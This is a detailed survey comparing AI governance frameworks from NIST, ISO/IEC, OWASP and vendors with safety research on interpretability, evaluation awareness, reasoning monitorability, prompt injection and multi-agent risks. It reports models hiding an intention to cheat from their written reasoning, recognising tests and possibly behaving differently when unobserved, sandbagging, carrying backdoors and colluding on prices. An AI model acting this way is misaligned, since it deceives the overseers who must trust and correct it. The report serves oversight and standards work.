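Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that autoencoders did worse than linear probes, in their case at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

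Both results still support looking inside models, because linear probes also use a model's activations. But a probe can detect only what someone has thought to label, whereas researchers hoped autoencoders would reveal features nobody was looking for.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders can recover known features, using artificial data built from 3,200 of them. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because a backdoor or a habit of deception might be active only rarely.

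The team then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as the normal ones.

| Measure (higher is better) | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| How well it rebuilds the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
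| How precisely changing features edits the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that good scores can't prove autoencoder features are meaningful. They don't show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions could still learn something. In one of them, each pattern could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The last row is the most worrying, because changing a feature should be a more demanding test than labelling it.

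### Looking inside a model before its release

Developers have begun to use these methods despite their weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's abilities and risks) that it had "experimented with" autoencoder features and other interpretability methods. By the summer they were a regular part of its work. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) both have a section on model internals, under the reliability of the alignment assessment.

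In the spring audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. A label such as "guilt" describes the text that activates a feature, and is not evidence that the model feels guilty. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) explains that Anthropic also suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test, to see whether its behaviour changed.

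Internal evidence could also show that a model has recognised a test, even if the model doesn't mention it in writing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice.

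Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

An invented example supports the objection. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts. If it never misbehaved in the 43% where awareness shaped a choice, its rate in the remaining 57% was about 1.8%. But the model might have misbehaved more when it thought nothing was real, as Anthropic's models may have done in the cybersecurity tests that reached real systems. In the extreme case, all the misbehaviour was in the 43% and the rate elsewhere was zero. The 43% figure is a reason to distrust the 1%, but a buyer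 can't tell from it whether the 1% is too high or too low.

### Written reasoning

A company without access to a model's internals may still be able to read the model's reasoning, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is easier to understand than activations, but a model can leave things out of it. For example, an OpenAI model learned to leave out its intention to cheat.

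The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable aid to oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already called it "a fragile capability" in January. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers use standard tests of how clear and faithful a model's reasoning is and report the results in model cards. These results would help an enterprise decide how much to rely on visible reasoning.

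### What NIST and ISO adopted

NIST's 2023 framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the framework, "explainability" refers to an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and "interpretability" refers to the meaning of the system's output given its purpose. Researchers use "interpretability" for the study of mechanisms, so a buyer and a supplier could agree on an "interpretable" model and expect different things.

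NIST had already published a fuller treatment, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021). Its principles are easy to apply to the shop.

| Principle | What it would mean for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent gives a reason when it refuses a refund |
| Meaningful | The customer understands the reason |
| Explanation accuracy | The reason is the one that actually led to the refusal |
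| Knowledge limits | The agent passes unfamiliar kinds of claim to an employee |

Explanation accuracy is the principle closest to research on model internals. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision, since an agent could be right to refuse a refund and still give the wrong reason. But they built the principles around the people who receive explanations, and say the focus is not on "algorithmic methods or computations themselves". Their definition of a system's "process" covers its design, workflow and documentation. A company could therefore describe how it built and runs a system without examining what the model computes.

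NIST goes further in its 2024 generative AI profile, where it suggests applying explanation methods and documenting the results (MS-2.9-001). One example is gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the output and requires access to the model's internal calculations. This suggestion and the one to verify alignment with a model's intended purpose are the closest NIST comes to asking for evidence about a model's inner workings, but it sets no standard for passing either.

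ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, its guidance on explainability, in September 2025. The document describes explainability methods and helps organisations choose between them according to who needs the explanation and why. It is a catalogue, so an organisation can follow it without using any particular method.

The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 accepts two kinds of explanation. A "rationale" identifies what affected the system's decision. A "justification" is information sufficient to reach the same decision, without assuming anything about what affected the system. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the customer was rude, but the order was also too old to return. "The order was too old" would be a valid justification, and so a valid explanation. It may satisfy the customer, who mainly wants to know whether the refusal was fair. But it would hide the fault from the shop until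 the agent refused a rude customer with a recent order.

The draft also distinguishes two things that people often confuse when they call a system a "black box". A "closed box" is a system whose user can obtain only its outputs, while an "opaque box" is one whose workings are not intelligible in themselves. If the shop moves from an online model to a downloaded one, the model is no longer a closed box, but it is still opaque because, as ISO/IEC notes, a decision process held in millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

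None of these documents requires evidence from a model's internals.

### Why the frameworks don't require internal evidence

One possible reason is that nobody has an agreed way to tell whether an explanation is correct. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Four years later, Kantamneni and colleagues still found no "ground truth" for the concepts a language model uses. Korznikov and colleagues then showed that the substitute measures can't distinguish a good autoencoder from a partly random one, so an auditor would not know how to interpret such a score.

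But an auditor may not need to know whether an explanation is complete. A developer could plant a fault in a copy of its model and see whether the people examining its internals find it, much as the shop can plant fake refunds to test its reviewer. Kantamneni and colleagues point to earlier work in which probes detected sleeper agents that researchers had created. This kind of test measures whether a method is useful for a particular purpose, which is all a control needs. The test could still overstate how well the method works, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

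Deployers' lack of access to weights is a weaker explanation. It is a good reason not to require internal evidence from a shop that deploys a model, but frameworks already contain duties that only developers can carry out, such as the EU code's evaluations for loss of control. Access is also no obstacle with open-weight models. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, though interpreting the results takes expertise that few shops have. A framework could assign the work to developers and have deployers request the results.

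The methods may also be too immature to standardise. In an April 2024 draft plan, NIST listed interpretability techniques among the topics needing "significant foundational work", JD Supra reports. Later events supported this caution, since a 2024 standard requiring sparse autoencoders would have prescribed a method that a leading laboratory made a lower priority in 2025. Anthropic's progress from experiments to routine audits shows that the methods can be useful, but a laboratory can use a tool to find leads long before an auditor can use it to pass or fail a product.

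The research's immaturity is therefore the best explanation for why the frameworks don't require a method, and a large part of that immaturity is the lack of a way to measure whether results are correct. But immaturity doesn't explain why the frameworks don't ask for disclosure. They could ask developers to report whether they examined a model's internals, what they compared the results with, and whether changing a suspicious feature changed the model's behaviour. The shop can already ask its supplier the same questions, which the supplier wouldn't answer by saying only that the model "explains its decisions".

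### Levels of adoption

| Finding | NIST four principles (2021) | NIST generative AI profile (2024) | ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need explanations suited to their purpose | 2 | 2 | At least 2 |
| A convincing explanation may not give the real cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A model's internals can reveal causes that its answers hide | 0 | 2 | At least 1 |
| Internal findings need checking against random baselines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

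The four principles get only a 1 for the second finding because they state that explanations should be accurate but provide no way to check. ISO/IEC distinguishes real causes from justifications but accepts either as an explanation. The profile gets a 2 for the third finding because a developer could perform and document gradient-based attribution, even though NIST doesn't mention searching for features or changing them. The zeros in the last row are partly due to timing, because Korznikov and colleagues published their random baselines after all three documents had appeared.

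## NIST, ISO, OWASP and vendor frameworks compared with the literature

A company that wants to use AI safely will choose one or two frameworks and work through them, rather than look up prompt injection, backdoors and human review separately. It will probably overlook whatever those frameworks leave out.

The main frameworks overlap substantially. They are strongest on documentation, access limits and testing, and weakest on what a model has learned. Published comparisons show a similar pattern, although some of their headline figures are less reliable than they appear.

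### What the control lists contain

The 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 cover nine subjects: policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The life cycle has the most, with nine. A typical one requires an organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system. Others require a way for staff to report concerns, a record of where data came from, and logs of what a system does in use.

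An organisation can omit a control if it explains why in its Statement of Applicability, which the auditor examines. According to Dhiman, other annexes give guidance on the controls and list sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability or drift in a model's performance.

NIST is working on control overlays for AI systems, which are more technical. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls and guidance, made by adapting a standard baseline to a particular situation. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies already use. For example, an overlay could explain how to apply the catalogue's least-privilege control to an agent's tools.

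NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists five planned volumes: an overview, then one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. Because developers get a separate volume, the shop should not have to work out which controls it can't apply. The volume on agents, which the shop needs most, comes last.

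The overlays bring research directly into enterprise controls, because NIST is drawing on its taxonomy of attacks and its draft guidance on misuse. They could also reach level 3 more easily than most guidance, since the catalogue has a companion volume of procedures for assessing each control. But the overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and the shop's agent may compromise none of these if it refunds everyone to close complaints.

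The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and marks which organisation in the supply chain is responsible for each objective. A matching questionnaire lets a buyer put the same questions to every supplier. The matrix is over six times as long as Annex A, but 17 of its domains come from the association's older matrix for cloud services and cover subjects such as encryption, data centres and staff. The remaining domain is model security. A company that already has good cloud security will therefore find much of the list familiar, and the number of controls is a poor guide to how much AI research they contain.

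### What vendors recommend, research and sell

Google released its Secure AI Framework in 2023 and later added a map of 15 risks, which separates the controls for companies that create models from those for companies that use them. One risk is "rogue actions", where an agent does something unintended, with or without an attacker. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, sets rules for its own product teams. It requires designers to keep users aware of automation bias, much as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does.

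Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a scoping matrix for generative AI with five levels based on what the customer is doing, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The customer's security duties grow with each level. The shop would be at the third level if it built its agent on a purchased model, and at the fourth if it fine-tuned that model on customer emails. Cisco's framework classifies threats to AI systems and covers security attacks and harmful content.

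Some of these companies also contribute research. Google DeepMind researchers helped design CaMeL, and Microsoft researchers invented Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that a model can recognise it. Microsoft has also published lessons from red teaming 100 of its products. A team that included Google DeepMind researchers got past both Spotlighting and Google's own Model Armor filter.

Sales may explain why vendors give so much space to products such as filters, but the gaps in their frameworks are too widespread for sales to be the main cause. All four companies sell some combination of filters, identity management, logging and monitoring, and their frameworks recommend these. None is known for selling a test of whether a human reviewer is paying attention, and their frameworks have little on that. However, ISO doesn't sell filters, and ISO/IEC 42001 also has nothing on tired reviewers.

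*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies choose to study, using 9,439 papers on generative AI written from January 2020 to March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. A language model helped classify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers covered a group of high-stakes subjects that included medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts, compared with 6% at the universities.

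The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about making models more capable. Only about 16% of those papers concerned safety at all, so 4% is not as small as it sounds. Strauss and colleagues found the high-stakes papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed a paper that described reward hacking in other words. They excluded system cards, where developers report many of their tests. The sample contains nothing from AWS or Cisco and ends before the 2025 experiments on blackmail and reward hacking.

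For a buyer, the most useful finding from Strauss and colleagues is that only four papers in their collection examined moderation and filtering. Companies sell these tools, so one would expect more papers if companies simply studied their own products. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or attract lawsuits. This is plausible, but a count of papers can't show why there are so few.

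### Counting mitigations and gaps

West and colleagues noted that few publications compare the technical controls in different frameworks. In the largest attempt so far, the MIT-led *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into 23 kinds. They tried using language models for the extraction but did it by hand, because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted mitigations.

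| Kind of mitigation | Number | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Monitoring after release | 50 | 9 |
| Safety engineering, such as limits on a model's behaviour | 38 | 7 |
| Security of models and infrastructure | 32 | 11 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Staged release | 8 | 5 |

Testing has 14 times as many entries as alignment (technical methods for making a model follow human intentions). This fits the six cases, in which frameworks readily adopted tests and limits but seldom anything that changes a model's goals.

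The ratio itself means less, because one document may divide testing into 20 separate actions and give alignment training a single line. NIST's generative AI profile and a 2023 British government paper supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, so their writers' habits strongly affect the totals. A test for misalignment would also count as testing, which makes alignment look more neglected than it is. Saeri and colleagues point out that frequency is not the same as importance, and they did not assess whether any mitigation works.

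The sample also poorly represents what an ordinary company reads. It omits ISO/IEC 42001 and OWASP's lists, most of its 13 documents deal with developers of the most capable models, and one is a California bill that never became law.

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues tried to measure gaps in governance documents directly. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's guidance for its 2023 framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, then rated how likely and how severe the harm would be. They recorded 136 concerns, 78 of them about the NIST guidance.

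According to the abstract, the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed", but this percentage is meant to be the share of the 78 recorded concerns rated high or extremely high. In a sense all 78 are unaddressed, because the researchers recorded only problems and did not count the risks that NIST handles well.

The percentage also doesn't match other figures in the paper. The section on NIST lists 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns, or 63% of the 78, and the discussion gives 56.41%. The same calculation yields 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the British toolkit, but the paper reports 75% and 80%. A different cut-off for "high" might explain the differences. Still, the three documents hardly differ by the paper's own ratings, so the figures can't support a ranking.

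Madhavan and colleagues traced 32 of the 78 NIST concerns to processes that NIST had not fully defined and another 20 to ambiguous wording, such as "acceptable limits", which NIST does not specify. Four outside experts checked some of the concerns, mainly the more serious ones, and the researchers discarded those the experts rejected. The audit ended in May 2024, two months before NIST published its much more specific generative AI profile.

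*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) compares five frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001, and finds that none has controls for employees using AI that their employer never approved. The shop might limit its own agent carefully while an employee pastes customers' complaints into a free chatbot at home. The finding is a little harsh, since a general rule about approved software would cover chatbots too. But a company that lists only the AI systems it bought would miss this unapproved use.

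*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares frameworks with 480 AI incidents. In 77.1% of them, the paper finds no evidence of the post-release monitoring required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act. Yet 48.8% show high alignment with NIST's framework, largely because of its provisions on taking systems out of service. The paper acknowledges that missing public evidence doesn't prove that nobody monitored the system, and the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Still, a company that withdraws a system after it has caused harm can look fairly good under one framework and bad under another.

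### Why matching controls by name misleads

Companies that face several frameworks often use a crosswalk, a table that pairs similar items so that the same work can satisfy more than one. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act and identifies three differences that crosswalks tend to hide.

Suppose the shop buys a system to screen job applicants. All three documents cover risk assessment, so a crosswalk would put them in the same row. But only the Act is law, and an ISO certificate doesn't show that the screening system meets the Act's requirements. The EU can give some standards a status that creates a presumption of compliance with the law for those who follow them. Dhiman warns that, until a standard has that status, treating a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance is a mistake that could create legal liability.

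The documents also apply to different things. The Act's duties apply to the particular screening system and depend on whether the company is its provider or deployer. The ISO standard covers the organisation, and NIST's framework covers risk management throughout a system's life. A good company-wide data policy could satisfy an ISO auditor even if the data behind the screening system were unsuitable. A company may therefore need several records for one control and several controls to meet one legal duty.

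"Risk" also has more than one meaning. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the screening system is high-risk even if the shop's tests find few errors. The email agent is probably not on the list, but it could still lose the shop a lot of money. Under NIST's method, the shop would assess both systems in context. Dhiman recommends recording the legal and the measured result separately, because good test results don't remove a legal duty. The shop also shouldn't neglect its email agent just because the law classes it as low-risk.

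The problem appears even in Dhiman's own tables. One row pairs the Act's article on human oversight with "Annex A oversight controls", although Annex A has no control devoted to human review. The row is a reasonable pointer to related material, but a company that used it as a checklist could wrongly think it had covered that duty. Dhiman proposes a shared register of controls that keeps these differences visible. No organisation has tested it in a field study, so its promised savings are unproven.

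### A profile with more of the research in it

The Berkeley researchers who commented on NIST's drafts have also written their own guidance, mainly for developers of large models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four functions as NIST and adds actions from NIST's generative AI profile.

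The Berkeley profile includes several findings that NIST omitted or barely covered. It warns that removing a backdoor may be impossible in practice, which is close to the main lesson of *Sleeper Agents*. It also covers deception, models that recognise their situation, and "sandbagging", where a model performs worse than it could on a test for dangerous abilities. It tells developers to track the risk of badly specified objectives even if they can't yet measure it, which avoids the common mistake of dropping a risk from a company's records because nobody has a number for it.

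The profile also sensibly recommends that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has much better information, access or ability than others in the supply chain. The shop would test its own permission limits, and the developer would look for backdoors.

The Berkeley profile includes these findings and uses NIST's structure, so that structure can't have kept them out of NIST's documents. But Barrett and colleagues left suitable interpretability methods and agents for a later version of the profile. No auditor certifies companies against it either, so the shop can't ask a supplier for a certificate.

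### Invented facts

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds. NIST lists this risk as "confabulation" in its generative AI profile and suggests checking the sources and citations in a model's answers. OWASP covers it under misinformation in its 2025 list. AWS, Google and Microsoft sell tools that compare an answer with the documents it should be based on.

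The frameworks have much less on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a correct answer, gives none for declining and deducts *k* points for an error, guessing raises the expected score when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) is above zero, where *p* is the chance of being right. The threshold for *p* is therefore *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The shop could score its own agent this way. OWASP's advice to label doubtful output "low certainty" also depends on calibration, because a label that doesn't track errors would mislead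 the reviewer.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the shop, the main claim might be that the agent will not send one customer's records to another. This could rest on two smaller claims: the database returns only the sender's own records, and the agent has no other way to reach customer data. Tests of the permission limits would support both. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions, such as that the customer sent the email, when someone else may have forged the address.

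The frameworks contain most of the material for a safety case but seldom require anyone to write one. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) observes that an organisation can follow NIST's framework completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. Navaie argues that claims about AI safety need safety cases, with stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. ISO already has a general standard for such arguments, ISO/IEC 15026-2, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require them. The EU code of practice comes closest, since developers who sign it must justify in writing why a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

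Other industries' safety cases offer a model, but they can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers and become a paperwork exercise, so a safety case needs a critical reader who is free to reject it.

### Many agents together

Agents that work well separately can still fail as a group. If a shop has five agents handle each refund in turn, and each agent makes an error in 2% of cases, about 10% of refunds will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. If all five run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, so using one to check another will help less than the shop expects.

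OWASP's list for agents has entries on insecure communication between agents and on failures that spread between them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes systems with several sub-agents in its definition of an agent system, and advises restricting communication to intended channels. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standards to cover collusion as well. Collusion is harder to control because most existing measures prevent forged messages or unauthorised access. They would not stop a shop's pricing agent and a competitor's from settling on higher prices if both were properly identified and acted within their permissions.

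### Findings and framework families

For each family, the table gives the highest level that any of its AI documents reaches. The vendor column covers the guidance that Google, Microsoft, AWS and Cisco publish for customers, along with Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

| Finding | NIST | ISO/IEC | OWASP | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that an agent reads can take control of it | 2 | 0 | At least 2 | 2 |
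| Attackers can tamper with data or models before the buyer receives them | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A system may act against its operator's intentions, so the operator needs ways to contain it | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A system may have learned the wrong goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliberate attacks reveal failures that ordinary tests miss | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewers tire and defer to the machine | 2 | 0 | 2 | At least 1 |
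| A model's internals can reveal causes that its answers hide | 2 | At least 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Models state invented facts with confidence | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Somebody should argue explicitly that a system is safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents that are safe alone can fail together | 2 | 0 | 2 | At least 1 |

NIST does best partly because it publishes so much. The shop would have to read four NIST documents to find everything in that column: the taxonomy of attacks, the October practices, the generative AI profile and the 2023 framework. The 2023 framework gets a 1 on safety arguments because it calls for a system to be "demonstrated to be safe" but doesn't specify what form the demonstration should take.

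ISO's zeros are mostly by design, since a standard for managing any AI system in any organisation can hardly list particular attacks. A certificate alone is therefore weak evidence that a supplier has considered these findings. OWASP's lists complement the ISO standard well because they name the specific dangers, and the standard requires somebody to be responsible for dealing with them.

The rows on wrong goals and safety arguments tie for the lowest scores, although misalignment is among the subjects that AI companies study most. Google's Frontier Safety Framework addresses misalignment, but it covers Google's own most capable models and gives customers nothing to apply. Outside the four families, the EU code of practice reaches level 2 on wrong goals and requires a written justification of safety, but only from developers.

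### Popular controls with little research behind them

Some controls also have little research behind them. Filtering is the clearest example, with only four papers in the collection that Strauss and colleagues examined. Later research on filtering has mostly concerned determined attackers. A buyer would also need to know how many ordinary attacks filters stop in daily use and how many legitimate customers they block, but much less is public about either.

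Similarly, most agent products use approval of individual actions, but few papers study it. Some evidence supports awareness training for staff, but in the flight-simulation experiments it reduced only one of two kinds of error.

Organisational measures have the weakest support relative to their popularity. Risk management appears in all 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues examined, and 35 mitigations concern boards and senior oversight. But Saeri and colleagues found that the documents define risk management inconsistently, which makes it hard to test whether it works. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

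That is not a good reason to drop these measures. An inventory and a named owner cost little, and other controls depend on them, since the shop can't limit an agent that nobody has listed or stop one that nobody is responsible for. The case is weaker for expensive additions, such as a committee that reviews every use of AI. The shop could at least record how often the committee changes a decision, and abolish it if it never does.

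### More frameworks on the way

By August 2026, Zenity's *coalition chaos* (2026) was tracking 18 AI security initiatives. At least six had started since April, but the rest are older, so they did not all appear in one year. Some share threat information or build tools and may never publish a list of controls. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten, and Anthropic in eight.

Seven initiatives are working on the security of agents, mostly without visible coordination, and Zenity warns that they could produce incompatible standards. Zenity has a stake in the outcome because it sells agent security and developed one of the competing standards, but any company choosing between the two documents called "ACS" already faces this problem. Willing (2026) reports the same difficulty from the buyers' side in *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise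 Buyers*. Only two or three of the 18 initiatives deal with catastrophic risks, and equally few with certification. Agent security, where NIST and OWASP already reach level 2, is attracting more initiatives than either.

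## How framework writers decide what to include

Framework writers have to choose a few dozen controls from a very large body of research, and the established organisations do this in quite different ways. OWASP holds a vote and now compares the results with incident records. NIST collects comments and then decides for itself. ISO and the European standards bodies need agreement among countries. All these organisations' published rules are incomplete, so some of their reasoning can be inferred only from what they accept and reject.

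### OWASP's vote and the incident records

Hundreds of practitioners help rank the risks in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, and until 2026 OWASP relied mostly on their judgment. The security company ReversingLabs reports that Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking.

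For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. It used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to identify the 6,639 records, or 86%, that contained enough detail to use. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders wanted the list to express a consensus, which a single noisy year of data could otherwise override. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely.

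The OWASP GenAI Security Project gave opinion three times as much weight as incidents when it ordered the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that incidents determined the order, because the project's download page describes its research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incident records | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
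|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | Close to the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | Close to the vote | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Averaging each entry's two ranks, with the vote weighted at 75%, would not produce this order. If misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the records, it would score 7.25 (0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2), which fits its seventh place. But prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, would score at least 3.5. An entry that came second in both would score 2.0 and rank above it, and sensitive information disclosure roughly fits that description. OWASP therefore probably used the size of each entry's vote as well as its rank, or made an allowance for incidents missing from the records. Invicti's account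 suggests an allowance, since it reports that what OWASP calls the "defense effect" is the main reason prompt injection stayed first.

### Whether good defences explain the low count

OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but someone could use the same argument to excuse a low count for any risk people worry about.

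OWASP's count doesn't show whether defences are strong or attackers are uninterested. The expected number of public records is *A* × *s* × *d* × *r*, where *A* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed, *d* the share of successes that the victim notices and *r* the share of those that reach a database. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts and defences stop all but 0.1%. That leaves 100 successful attacks, the same number as if attackers made only 100 attempts and nothing stopped them. If victims notice a tenth of the successful attacks and publish a tenth of what they notice, the database gains one record in either case.

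The other evidence on whether defences keep the count low is mixed. Some newer models resist most known attacks, but adaptive attackers got past all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes that explanation less likely. Limits on permissions could still prevent harm after an attacker has fooled the model. But if such limits were widespread, excessive agency should also be rare in the records, and it isn't. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, called excessive agency the risk on which the experts' views most clearly match the record.

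Some injections may also be recorded under another category. If an email tricks the shop's agent into sending out a customer's address, a classifier could file the incident under prompt injection (the cause), excessive agency (the condition that allowed it) or sensitive information disclosure (the result). Classification errors could also change the order of the smaller categories, since an error rate of just 5% would put about 330 of the 6,639 records in the wrong category.

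Misinformation, by contrast, is probably overcounted, because a false answer needs no attacker and the person who receives it can often see that it is false. Many such incidents may also be minor. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a nonexistent software flaw and an engineer loses three hours. A plain count would give that the same weight as the theft of a customer database. Still, OWASP's voters are mostly security practitioners, who may rank misinformation low because fixing it is usually somebody else's job.

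Researchers could test OWASP's explanation by running decoy email agents that hold only invented customer data. They would give half the agents standard defences and expose all of them to ordinary email for several months. If attackers often succeeded against the undefended agents but rarely against the others, OWASP would be right. Few successes against either group would suggest attackers weren't trying very hard. Frequent successes against both would mean the defences don't work and the public databases are missing most incidents. Email and cloud providers could also publish how many attempts they block, which would supply a figure for *A*.

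The EU's new Cyber Resilience Act will help a little. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* that the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If a company gives its agent too many permissions and loses customer data, the manufacturer may have nothing to report.

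### NIST's tiers of readiness

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) gives the fullest account of when a subject is ready for a standard. Its criteria are for international standards and don't bind NIST's own guidance, though the same thinking probably influences both. NIST considered four things: whether people widely recognise the need for a standard, whether international participation would improve it, whether having it soon would make it much more useful, and whether the necessary science exists or could be developed. NIST applied these criteria by judgement rather than by scoring, and wrote that the field still needed a rigorous way to evaluate readiness.

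| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods, the origins of digital content, risk management, security and privacy, disclosure between developers and deployers, training data, incident response |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Energy use of models, ways to check whether an organisation meets a standard, shared test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability, human-AI configuration, performance of AI hardware |

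The top tier contains most of the subjects on which frameworks now offer usable controls. Within that tier, NIST noted that methods for red teaming and for measuring how well a safeguard reduces a risk might need more work. The measurement gap partly explains why so few controls come with a test of whether they work.

NIST wrote that researchers had proposed many explainability techniques but had not established how useful they were, or for what. Human-AI configuration, meaning how people and AI systems work together, lacked measures of performance, bias and trust, and NIST wanted these measures before organisations relied on such arrangements in critical operations. In the same month, the EU published its AI Act, which legally requires human oversight. None of the tiers includes misalignment as a topic.

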